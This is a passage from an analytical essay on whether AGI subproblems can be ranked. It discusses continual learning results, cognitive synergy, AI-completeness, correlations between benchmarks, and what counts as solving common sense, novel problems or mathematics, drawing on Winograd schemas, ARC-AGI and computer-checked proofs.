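A model can retain a lot of information without getting better at its task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems improve with experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it makes. An agent that learns the naming conventions early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

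They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. The gain is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the largest improvement possible. A system that scores 0.2 out of 1 without experience and 0.4 with it has gained 25%, because it improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8. The table gives average gains for two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

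| Form of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Automatic retrieval (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| A playbook revised after each question (ACE) | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat notes and playbooks, but retrieval tied with it on GPT-5.4, and the margins of error were wide. The largest gain in the table is the largest of any system they tested, and it is only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% from the full history, less than the older Sonnet 4.6.

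Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained 65.1% on predicting sales. The best system overall learned almost nothing on disease studies, apparently because of misleading correlations, although experts had confirmed that the task was learnable. Asawa and colleagues used sequences only tens of problems long and tested no method that changes a model's weights.

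### Learning in the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some methods rewrite prompts and others change weights. The researchers taught the model to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. One prompt-rewriting method improved the finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation, in which the previous version of the model acts as teacher for the next, kept old skills best and was the only method to finish all three subjects at or above its starting level.

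Self-distillation did worse when facts changed. The researchers took facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested whether the model could replace an outdated one without altering the rest. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, adapted best to these updates but was sensitive to noisy rewards. They conclude that continual learning is not a single capability. If so, a table like the video editor's should split its memory row into several, each with its own gain and difficulty. *RADE* (2026) similarly advises against changing weights to meet every demand for continual learning. It would reserve weight changes for stable patterns and test for lost abilities before and after each update.

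Rehearsal can reduce forgetting considerably. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model several sets of facts in turn. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set, but 84.8% if it rehearsed earlier material along with each new set. It still recalled only 31.0% of all the facts, compared with 61.2% for a model that trained on everything at once. Six rounds of updates also lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 13.7 points, so an assistant that learned a client's preferences this way might become worse at its job.

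Forgetting may be less severe in the largest models. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers spent years on the wrong problem. They studied small networks that forget easily, but he says size and broad pretraining greatly reduce forgetting. The effect of size is not settled, because Transformer had reported some evidence that larger language models forget more. Lampinen thinks the main gap is now cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, whereas language models benefit less than one might hope from the tasks they have already learned.

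New designs have so far mostly addressed forgetting. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters and beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Liu told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made the model forget a little less.

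Douglas's prediction for 2026 looked premature by autumn. In October, *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) was still comparing places in a model to store new knowledge so that continual updates would not degrade existing knowledge.

### A bottleneck with a way round it

Suppose the AI video editor keeps notes on its client, and the notes help it remember his taste 75% of the time instead of 30%. It now produces 420 good edits in a thousand. Perfect memory would add another 140, but perfect software skills would add 180, so software is now the bottleneck even though memory isn't solved. If the chances of success and the effort required stay the same, the expected return from memory research falls from 3.9 extra edits per researcher-year to 1.4.

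Ranking by bottleneck can therefore mislead if it compares having a perfect component with having none, when the realistic alternative is an easier substitute. Coding agents are the best example. According to Amodei, some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code themselves by February 2026, even though continual learning had not been solved in the model. A company that had held back its coding agents until they could learn like employees would have waited for something its customers did not need. Lampinen considers continual learning very important but accepts that it is not obviously necessary for any particular goal.

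A reader of Patel's essay suggested a company-wide workaround, which is to treat thousands of agents as one learner. Even if each skill took a thousand times more data than a person needs, the copies could gather it in parallel, retrain the shared model, and master new jobs faster than people do. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The approach also does little to help an agent learn one client's taste in video, because no other copy is learning it.

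A simple ranking omits some of the effort involved in solving continual learning by updating a model's weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if models keep learning after release. Developers would then have to repeat or replace those tests.

The case for ranking continual learning first is strongest where the workarounds stop working. If the editor's notes become less useful as its history grows, and its success at remembering falls below 70%, memory becomes the bottleneck again. The low scores on *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that this is a risk in jobs that require an agent to work out a hidden pattern and revise it when conditions change. Bouchard's standard for AGI is a system that learns as a human does, so no workaround would meet it. Under an economic definition, the priority depends on how much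 of the world's work resembles editing Patel's videos rather than programming.

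## Arguments that the subproblems cannot be ranked

All three kinds of ranking assume that the subproblems are separate enough to compare. Four arguments challenge that assumption, and some also imply that nobody could tell a half-finished AGI from a failed project.

### Cognitive synergy

Researchers can roughly agree on tests for a finished AGI, such as earning a university degree, but not on a test for being halfway there. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggest that cognitive synergy explains this. Suppose AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten matches a person, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. The number ten is illustrative, and they expect other sets of components would work too.

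A simple model shows how this could happen. Each of ten components has a quality between 0 and 1, and the performance of the whole is the product of the ten qualities. If eight components are perfect and two have a quality of 0.1, performance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Fully repairing one weak component raises performance to 0.1, and repairing the other raises it to 1. The second repair adds ten times as much as the first, even if both took the same work.

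The insurance clerk and the video editor were also product models, and their components could be ranked, so multiplication alone does not prevent ranking. Ranking becomes difficult when people can see only what the whole system achieves. In the comments under the post, Goertzel accepts that researchers who share a design can measure progress on it from the inside, provided the design is sound.

Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger hypothesis, "tricky" cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, some much simpler program does better than any six of the ten components without the other four. This could be because a component is harder to build when it must cooperate with nine others than when it works alone. They say this fits their experience with OpenCog, their attempt to build AGI from cooperating parts. If the hypothesis is right, some narrow program would beat the unfinished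 AGI on every test, and a funder who backed the winner would drop the project that was on the right path.

To get around this, readers suggested combining many tests, but Goertzel answered that a collection of specialized programs would still get the better average. They also suggested asking for a record of how a system had learned its skills. Goertzel replied that developers could build in the finished skill and reveal it gradually. He thought the most promising test was a wide range of tasks not announced in advance. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve sharply, and then improve steadily.

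Language models are evidence against both versions of the hypothesis. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics despite a zero for long-term memory storage, whereas in the product model a zero on any component makes the whole system worthless. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that early language models overtook specialized programs on many language tasks, contrary to the tricky version's prediction that specialized programs will do better. GPT-6 Astra also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which resemble the test Goertzel preferred, while continual learning was still unsolved.

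Synergy may apply to systems that engineers assemble from separate parts, as in OpenCog, but not to a single network trained on everything. The difficulty would then come from one way of building AGI rather than from intelligence itself.

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that weak interim results need not mean a project is on the wrong path. But a project that is on the wrong path can use the same defence. In the product model, ten mediocre components, each at 60%, give 0.6% of full performance, compared with 1% for the system with eight perfect components. An outsider could hardly distinguish the two systems, although the first needs improvements to all ten components and the second to only two. Goertzel and Wigmore say they would welcome a rigorous test. Until one exists, a project that appeals to synergy could at least announce which component it will finish next and how large a jump in performance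 it expects.

### AI-completeness

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, such as deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance. Any NP-complete problem can be quickly converted into any other, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. In a 1987 dissertation, Erik Mueller made the same claim about AI problems, that whoever solved one could solve the others. Ranking such problems by difficulty would be pointless. If problem A converts into problem B, then A is no harder than B, apart from the work of converting it, so two problems that convert into each other are equally hard.

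In his 1990s encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Shapiro calls a field AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He gives a separate reason for each field being AI-complete. Four of his fields roughly correspond to abilities among the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues score, so one can check whether those fields advanced together.

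| Field | Shapiro's reason for calling it AI-complete | Closest scored ability | GPT-5, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge, and language can express nearly all knowledge | Reading and writing | 10 |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Together they are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence | On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
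| Vision | Interpreting images correctly may take general intelligence | Visual processing | 4 |
| Learning | The ultimate learning machine would acquire everything else | Long-term memory storage | 0 |

Shapiro's fifth field, robotics, has no counterpart because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill. If the fields were equivalent, a system with full marks in one should have full marks in all. Researchers once called both object recognition and machine translation AI-complete, but programs could name objects in photographs years before any could hold a sensible conversation, which also counts against equivalence.

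A defender can answer that these successes concern easier versions of the problems. Shapiro's standard for language is the competence of a native speaker, and he calls vision AI-complete only on a broad reading of what it means to interpret an image. Perhaps a perfect translator of jokes, contracts and poems would need to understand everything people understand. But if only perfect versions count, their equivalence is of little help in planning research, because laboratories work on limited versions, which clearly differ in difficulty. Similarly, NP-complete problems are equivalent in theory, but programs quickly solve many of the cases that arise in practice.

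The analogy is also weaker than it looks. Computer scientists prove that two problems are equivalent by giving a procedure that converts one into the other, but nobody has a procedure for turning a perfect vision system into a translator. Shapiro argues only that each field needs general intelligence, and a system might acquire no more of it than its task requires.

### A single general method

Language models learned to translate, summarize and answer questions from the same training. The items on a list of subproblems may therefore all stem from a single problem. If so, ranking them would be pointless, because solving that problem would solve them all.

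*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument for relying on general methods. It argues that over 70 years, methods that used growing computing power beat methods that relied on human knowledge of a subject. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search and self-play succeeded in Go two decades later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers also gave up hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes.

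Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers are drawn to built-in knowledge because it helps at first, but progress later levels off. He advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, because the complexity of the world is endless. Instead, he says researchers should build only methods that can discover such things, and names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. A laboratory that took this advice would not rank vision against planning, but it would still have to rank methods by how much they gain from extra computing power.

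Sutton's cases show that similar methods won in several fields, but they do not show that a single system improved in all of them. The program that beat Kasparov could not play Go. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep some human design. They use convolution, which applies the same analysis to every part of an image, so a network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

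### How far abilities rise together

If one problem underlies the whole list, a model that is good at one test should be good at the others. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how closely different benchmarks agree in ranking the same models, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

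Researchers often summarize such results with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, this component captures a share of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For twelve tests, the share is 8% if they are unrelated and 81% if every pair has a correlation of 0.79. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks and a share of 79%, close to the formula's 81%.

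Other studies found similar patterns, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The largest is by Ilić and Gignac (2024), which Kearns (2026) reviews along with others in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The studies' statistical methods differ somewhat, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

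| Study | Models | Tests | Variation along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Krakauer says the figure is typically 40% to 60% in people. Epoch AI put it at about half for AI models, in an analysis that covered a more varied set of tests and estimated missing scores.

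These correlations may arise partly because scores rise over time. Suppose a company improves its models in law by hiring lawyers to write practice tasks, and in music by buying recordings. The two efforts are unrelated, but if both scores rise ten points a year, they will correlate perfectly across five years of models. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu did the same with a related measure, it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true fall could be anywhere from zero to over 30 points.

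Removing the trend is an imperfect correction. It also removes any real general progress, since later models may be better at everything for a common reason. And it does not remove the effect of money. Among models released in the same month, those from the richest companies may lead on every test because their developers paid for improvement in every subject.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent world, developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a laboratory hardly needs a list of subproblems in the deep world, while in the contingent world it has to rank them by return on effort because each gain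 takes separate work.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. It separates models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern is only borderline statistically significant. Epoch AI considers companies' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though that spending might still produce broad gains.

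Krakauer also reports signs of specialization. After he removed the main component from five tests, seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated. Much of this follows from how the component was removed. The five tests have nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that is then above zero on one test must be below zero on another. The ten correlations would therefore average about −0.25 whatever the tests measured, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. He also found that on four of the tests, the main component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to specialize in reasoning. This is limited evidence because the later group contained only four models.

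Zhu tested how much information is lost by summarizing a model's ability in a single number. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation on four tests of professional and agent work, while a description with three dimensions explained 81%. This advantage disappeared with another prediction method, though that method fitted the data less well. On tests like these, a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models.

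But the tests in such studies leave out some of the largest gaps. If every model scores zero on a test, the test cannot correlate with anything, so it drops out of the analysis. This was true of lasting memory in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten abilities, and seven of those scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Mathematics went from 4 points to 10, on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, and auditory processing from 0 to 6. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

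The argument from a single method therefore seems right about part of the list. A laboratory has little reason to rank the abilities that improve anyway as models get bigger and train on more data, but it still has to rank the ones that don't. Sutton's supporters can reply that a general method will eventually produce lasting memory too. That may well happen, but someone has to find the method first, and a laboratory has to decide how much to spend looking for it.

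### A missing theory

The physicist David Deutsch has a more basic objection to such lists. In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay, he argues that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that nobody knows how they do it. Programmers cannot specify the right outputs in advance, since a new explanation is one that nobody has thought of yet. He also does not think that making programs better at what they already do will produce it. He wants a philosophical theory that would show, from a program's design alone, whether the program had this ability.

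Deutsch's argument implies that without that theory, nobody can know what the parts of general intelligence are. Planning and memory are things people can do, but they may not correspond to anything a designer would build separately. Deutsch even considers it plausible that only one idea is missing, because the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are small. A list of six or ten subproblems could then be entirely wrong.

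The history of flight shows how much a theory can change a list of subproblems. Early inventors tried to copy the feathers and flapping of birds, whose wings provide both lift and propulsion. In 1799 George Cayley proposed separating the two, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for propulsion. That separation made it possible for the Wright brothers to judge, a century later, that wings and engines were well advanced and that control of the aircraft needed the most work.

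The example also suggests, in reply to Deutsch, that a partial theory may be enough to produce a useful list. Cayley's division was rough, and a good mathematical theory of lift came into general use only after the Wrights had flown. Sometimes researchers need even less theory, since the symbol-like mechanisms in language models emerged without anyone designing them, and evolution produced human intelligence without any theory.

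Deutsch could answer that solving problems is not the same as creating explanations, so none of this brings AGI closer. The dispute then depends on the definition of AGI. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that passes the tests is an AGI whether or not anyone understands it, and failed tests show what is missing. By Deutsch's standard, the tests cannot settle whether a system is an AGI. His argument does put the theory itself first, but it gives no indication of how close anyone is to finding it.

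### What each argument excludes

The four arguments affect laboratories and forecasters differently. A laboratory needs a ranking to plan its research, while a forecaster can do without one but must be able to recognize partial progress.

| Argument | If it is right, can anyone put the subproblems in order? | Can anyone see partial progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive synergy | Yes, if researchers can measure the components inside the system | Not from performance, until nearly all the components work |
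| AI-completeness | Only limited versions of the problems | Only on limited versions |
| A single general method | Not the abilities, only the methods | Yes, on most abilities at once |
| A missing theory | Only by putting the theory first | No, until someone has the theory |

The arguments do not support one another. If a single method improves most abilities together, scores should rise broadly and fairly steadily. Under cognitive synergy, they should stay low and then jump. The rise in scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore favours the single-method argument over cognitive synergy, at least for language models. It does not count against Deutsch's argument, which is compatible with any test score. Scores are therefore no use to a forecaster who accepts his view. A forecaster who accepts the single-method view can follow them, but also needs to watch separately for abilities that do not rise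 with the rest, such as lasting memory.

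## What would count as a solved subproblem

A forecaster who counts solved subproblems has to know when one is solved. For some problems this is easy. Mathematicians settle a conjecture by proving it, and a computer can check every step of the proof. Researchers have solved a game, in the strict sense, when they know how it ends under perfect play. They have known since 2007 that checkers ends in a draw. Chess is still unsolved, even though a program beat the world champion in 1997.

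Common sense, planning and generalization have no clear end point. There is no statement to prove, and nobody can check every situation in which a person might need them. People therefore have to choose a standard for calling them solved, and they often don't say which one. Much of the argument over whether AI has solved anything comes from these unstated standards.

### Five criteria

The easiest standard to apply is a pass on a benchmark that researchers named in advance, but a system can pass without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, includes 25 public games. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying the moves of human players, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games.

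Tests of the same ability with questions the developers have never seen would expose the replay program at once, but they are usually too small to reveal rare failures. A model with a 3% error rate will answer 100 new questions without a mistake about one time in twenty, so a perfect score hardly rules that rate out. To show that its error rate is below one in a thousand, a model would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

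Human-level reliability, including in rare cases, is therefore a separate criterion. It matters most in long jobs, because each step is another chance to fail.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

On most benchmarks, 99% and 99.9% look almost the same. The table assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If a system caught and repaired half its errors, the 37% would rise to 61%. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison looks at how often they make errors and what kind they make. If two bookkeepers each get one entry in a thousand wrong, the one who is off by a few cents does less harm than the one who adds three zeros.

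Engineers often care only whether a component works inside a larger system, and an unreliable component can. If a model's attempted proofs are wrong nine times in ten, but a checker rejects every wrong one, the pair has a 99.5% chance of finding a correct proof within 50 independent attempts. Reliability is also not enough to make a component useful. A calculator never gets a sum wrong, but it is useless to a system that can't work out which numbers to enter.

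The last criterion is an explanation of why the method works, which would help people predict where it will fail. An explanation does not guarantee good performance. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that attempts ARC puzzles without a neural network. People can read every step of its reasoning, but it scored only 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Large language models score far higher, but nobody can read their workings in the same way.

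### Common sense: the Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed sentence pairs like this in 2011 as a test of common sense. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

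The two sentences in a schema differ by only a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. The examiner picks one of the two at random, so a simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun is right half the time. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that can be solved by word association. They would reject "The racecar zoomed past the school bus because it was going so fast," since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People get about 95% of the schemas right.

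Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the test's history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original schemas, and Vid Kocijan, as a graduate student, built the first system that did much better than chance. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the schemas themselves to 2018, at 57.1%. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. Both systems used language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems.

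Some of the schemas were flawed. Other researchers found that word associations could solve 37 sentences in a set of 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the homeowner has to get "it" repaired. The question is what "it" refers to, and people repair roofs more often than trees. A program that knew only these associations and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The flaw can't explain the later score of 90.1%, because a model with that score must have solved at least 209 of the other 236 sentences.

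Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed other explanations, including lenient scoring and knowledge that leaked in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models fell considerably. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the schemas are easy for people to solve and for examiners to mark, but are not an adequate test of common sense. In other words, the schemas lacked construct validity, which a test has when it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

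Kocijan and colleagues trace this partly to a mistaken inference. People seem to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, so the designers assumed a machine would have to do the same. The schemas also covered too little. Only one dealt with reasoning about what other people know or believe, and hardly any drew on crafts or farming. The designers also did not ask for explanations, because they had no clear way to grade them. Even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick the right explanation for it.

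To see how much the mistaken inference matters, suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have common sense, and 95 of those 100 pass the test. If 5% of the other 900 also pass, that adds 45 systems, so 68% of the systems that pass have common sense. If training on large amounts of text enables 60% of the 900 to pass, the figure falls to 15%. A pass is then still evidence of common sense, but much weaker than the test's designers expected.

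Kocijan and colleagues suggested better tests, such as having a system read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. By late 2026 AI agents did both every day, so models had advanced on harder tests too, but they were still not as dependable as people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. This is his impression rather than a measurement, but understanding a request is a good example of what people mean by common sense.

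### Novel problems: three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to make memorization useless, so each of its coloured-grid puzzles has its own rule. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games to isolate four further abilities: exploring, working out how the game behaves, finding the goal, and planning how to reach it.

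| Version | What it isolates | Early scores | High scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Inferring a new rule from a few examples | About 20% | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Combining several rules | 0% to 1.3% | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Exploring, finding the goal and planning | 0.1% to 0.5% | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up |

The 20% was the winning score in a 2020 competition, by a team that used brute-force search through combinations of hand-written rules. Larger language models did little better until late 2024, when OpenAI's models began to reason at length before answering. The 97.5% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists early scores of 0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By December 2025 the best commercial model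 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. A year later the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won the annual competition with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Each version of ARC-AGI was saturated faster than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 took about five years, ARC-AGI-2 no more than 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 six months. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was very uneven. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

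Saturation alone doesn't show whether models have acquired the ability or learned the format. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, hardly any such puzzle is new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle written as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though that doesn't prove it had seen enough to make reasoning unnecessary.

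In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 also tests other abilities, so the low score doesn't prove that the model's ability failed to generalize. To find out whether models had only learned the format of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize would need puzzles that combine rules in the same way but look different.

ARC Prize tried to build such a difference into ARC-AGI-3. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, and the designers rejected games that were too similar to one another. To judge similarity, they would write one program that solved two games and compare its length with that of two separate programs. If the single program was less than half as long, the games probably had too much in common. High scores on the hidden games are therefore better evidence of generalization than high scores on the older puzzles, at least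 for games of this kind.

Whether a subproblem counts as solved also depends on which people AI is compared with. ARC Prize describes its tasks as 100% solvable by humans, but for ARC-AGI-3 this means at least two of about ten people finished each game. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they attempted. GPT-5.2 had passed that level when the best models still scored well below 100%.

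### The effect of the surrounding software

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, ARC Prize's standard one, which keeps only the model's notes, and OpenAI's own, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. Other models show a similar gap between harnesses. The results below are from ARC Prize for GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal for the other two models.

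| Model | Standard harness | Company's own software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning helped it more than extra reasoning did. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With OpenAI's software, which preserved the reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

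ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it finished. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. One that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, although many would say it had solved the games.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company used its own software to get a score above Opus 5's 30.2%. ARC Prize replied that it needs one standard set-up to compare models fairly.

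It also has good reason to distrust harnesses in general, because much of the intelligence in a system that uses one comes from the people who wrote the harness. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

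This objection is weaker for software that preserves a model's reasoning in any task and contains no strategy for the games. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the higher scores are arguably fairer to compare with theirs. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models, but a judgment of whether anyone has built a system that can master unfamiliar games should count the software as part of the system.

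### Mathematics and computer-checked proofs

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude later shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

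Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes several other proofs from the same month. OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved Valiant's conjecture of 1979, which says that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. OpenAI also proved that the work needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n* to the power 2.25, and no more slowly. A third result was a faster version of the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly.

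These particular problems will stay solved whatever later tests show. Solving them is also unusually good evidence about a model's ability to prove theorems, because an open problem has no existing answer for the model to memorize. The proof checker rejects wrong proofs, however often the model makes mistakes. But people still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

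Besides proving theorems, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and invent concepts for answering them. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the new proofs as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas. The proofs already provide some evidence that it can. According to Root.cz, many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (multi-dimensional tables of numbers), so the models seem to have produced general tools as well as individual answers.

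In mathematics, the criterion of explanation can apply to the theorem or to the system that proved it. A proof explains why a theorem is true, at least to someone who can follow it. At a thousand lines a day, reading the first version of the Riemann proof would take about 48 years, and reading the short one would take 76 days. But neither version explains how Claude was able to find the proof, or lets us predict which problems Claude will fail to solve.

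### Do the goalposts move?

AI optimists often complain that critics move the goalposts. When a machine passes a test that supposedly required intelligence, the critics say the test never mattered and propose a harder one. If they always do this, no result could persuade them. The critics reply that a test is flawed if a system can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure, and that researchers should replace flawed tests.

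The history of the Winograd schemas supports the critics. In February 2011, eight years before the schemas were solved, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that clever engineers would find brute-force ways to solve them without any understanding. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Both raised these points before any system had passed, so they weren't making excuses after the event. Kocijan and colleagues had put their hopes in the schemas and did change their minds afterwards, but they had evidence of how models could pass without common sense.

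The complaint applies more strongly to the ARC-AGI series. ARC Prize wants the series to measure the gap between AI and human-level intelligence, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". Each new version concentrates on what models can't yet do, so its first scores will be low however much progress there has been. Anyone who looks only at the latest version will always think AI has barely started, because the record of progress is in the earlier versions that models have mastered.

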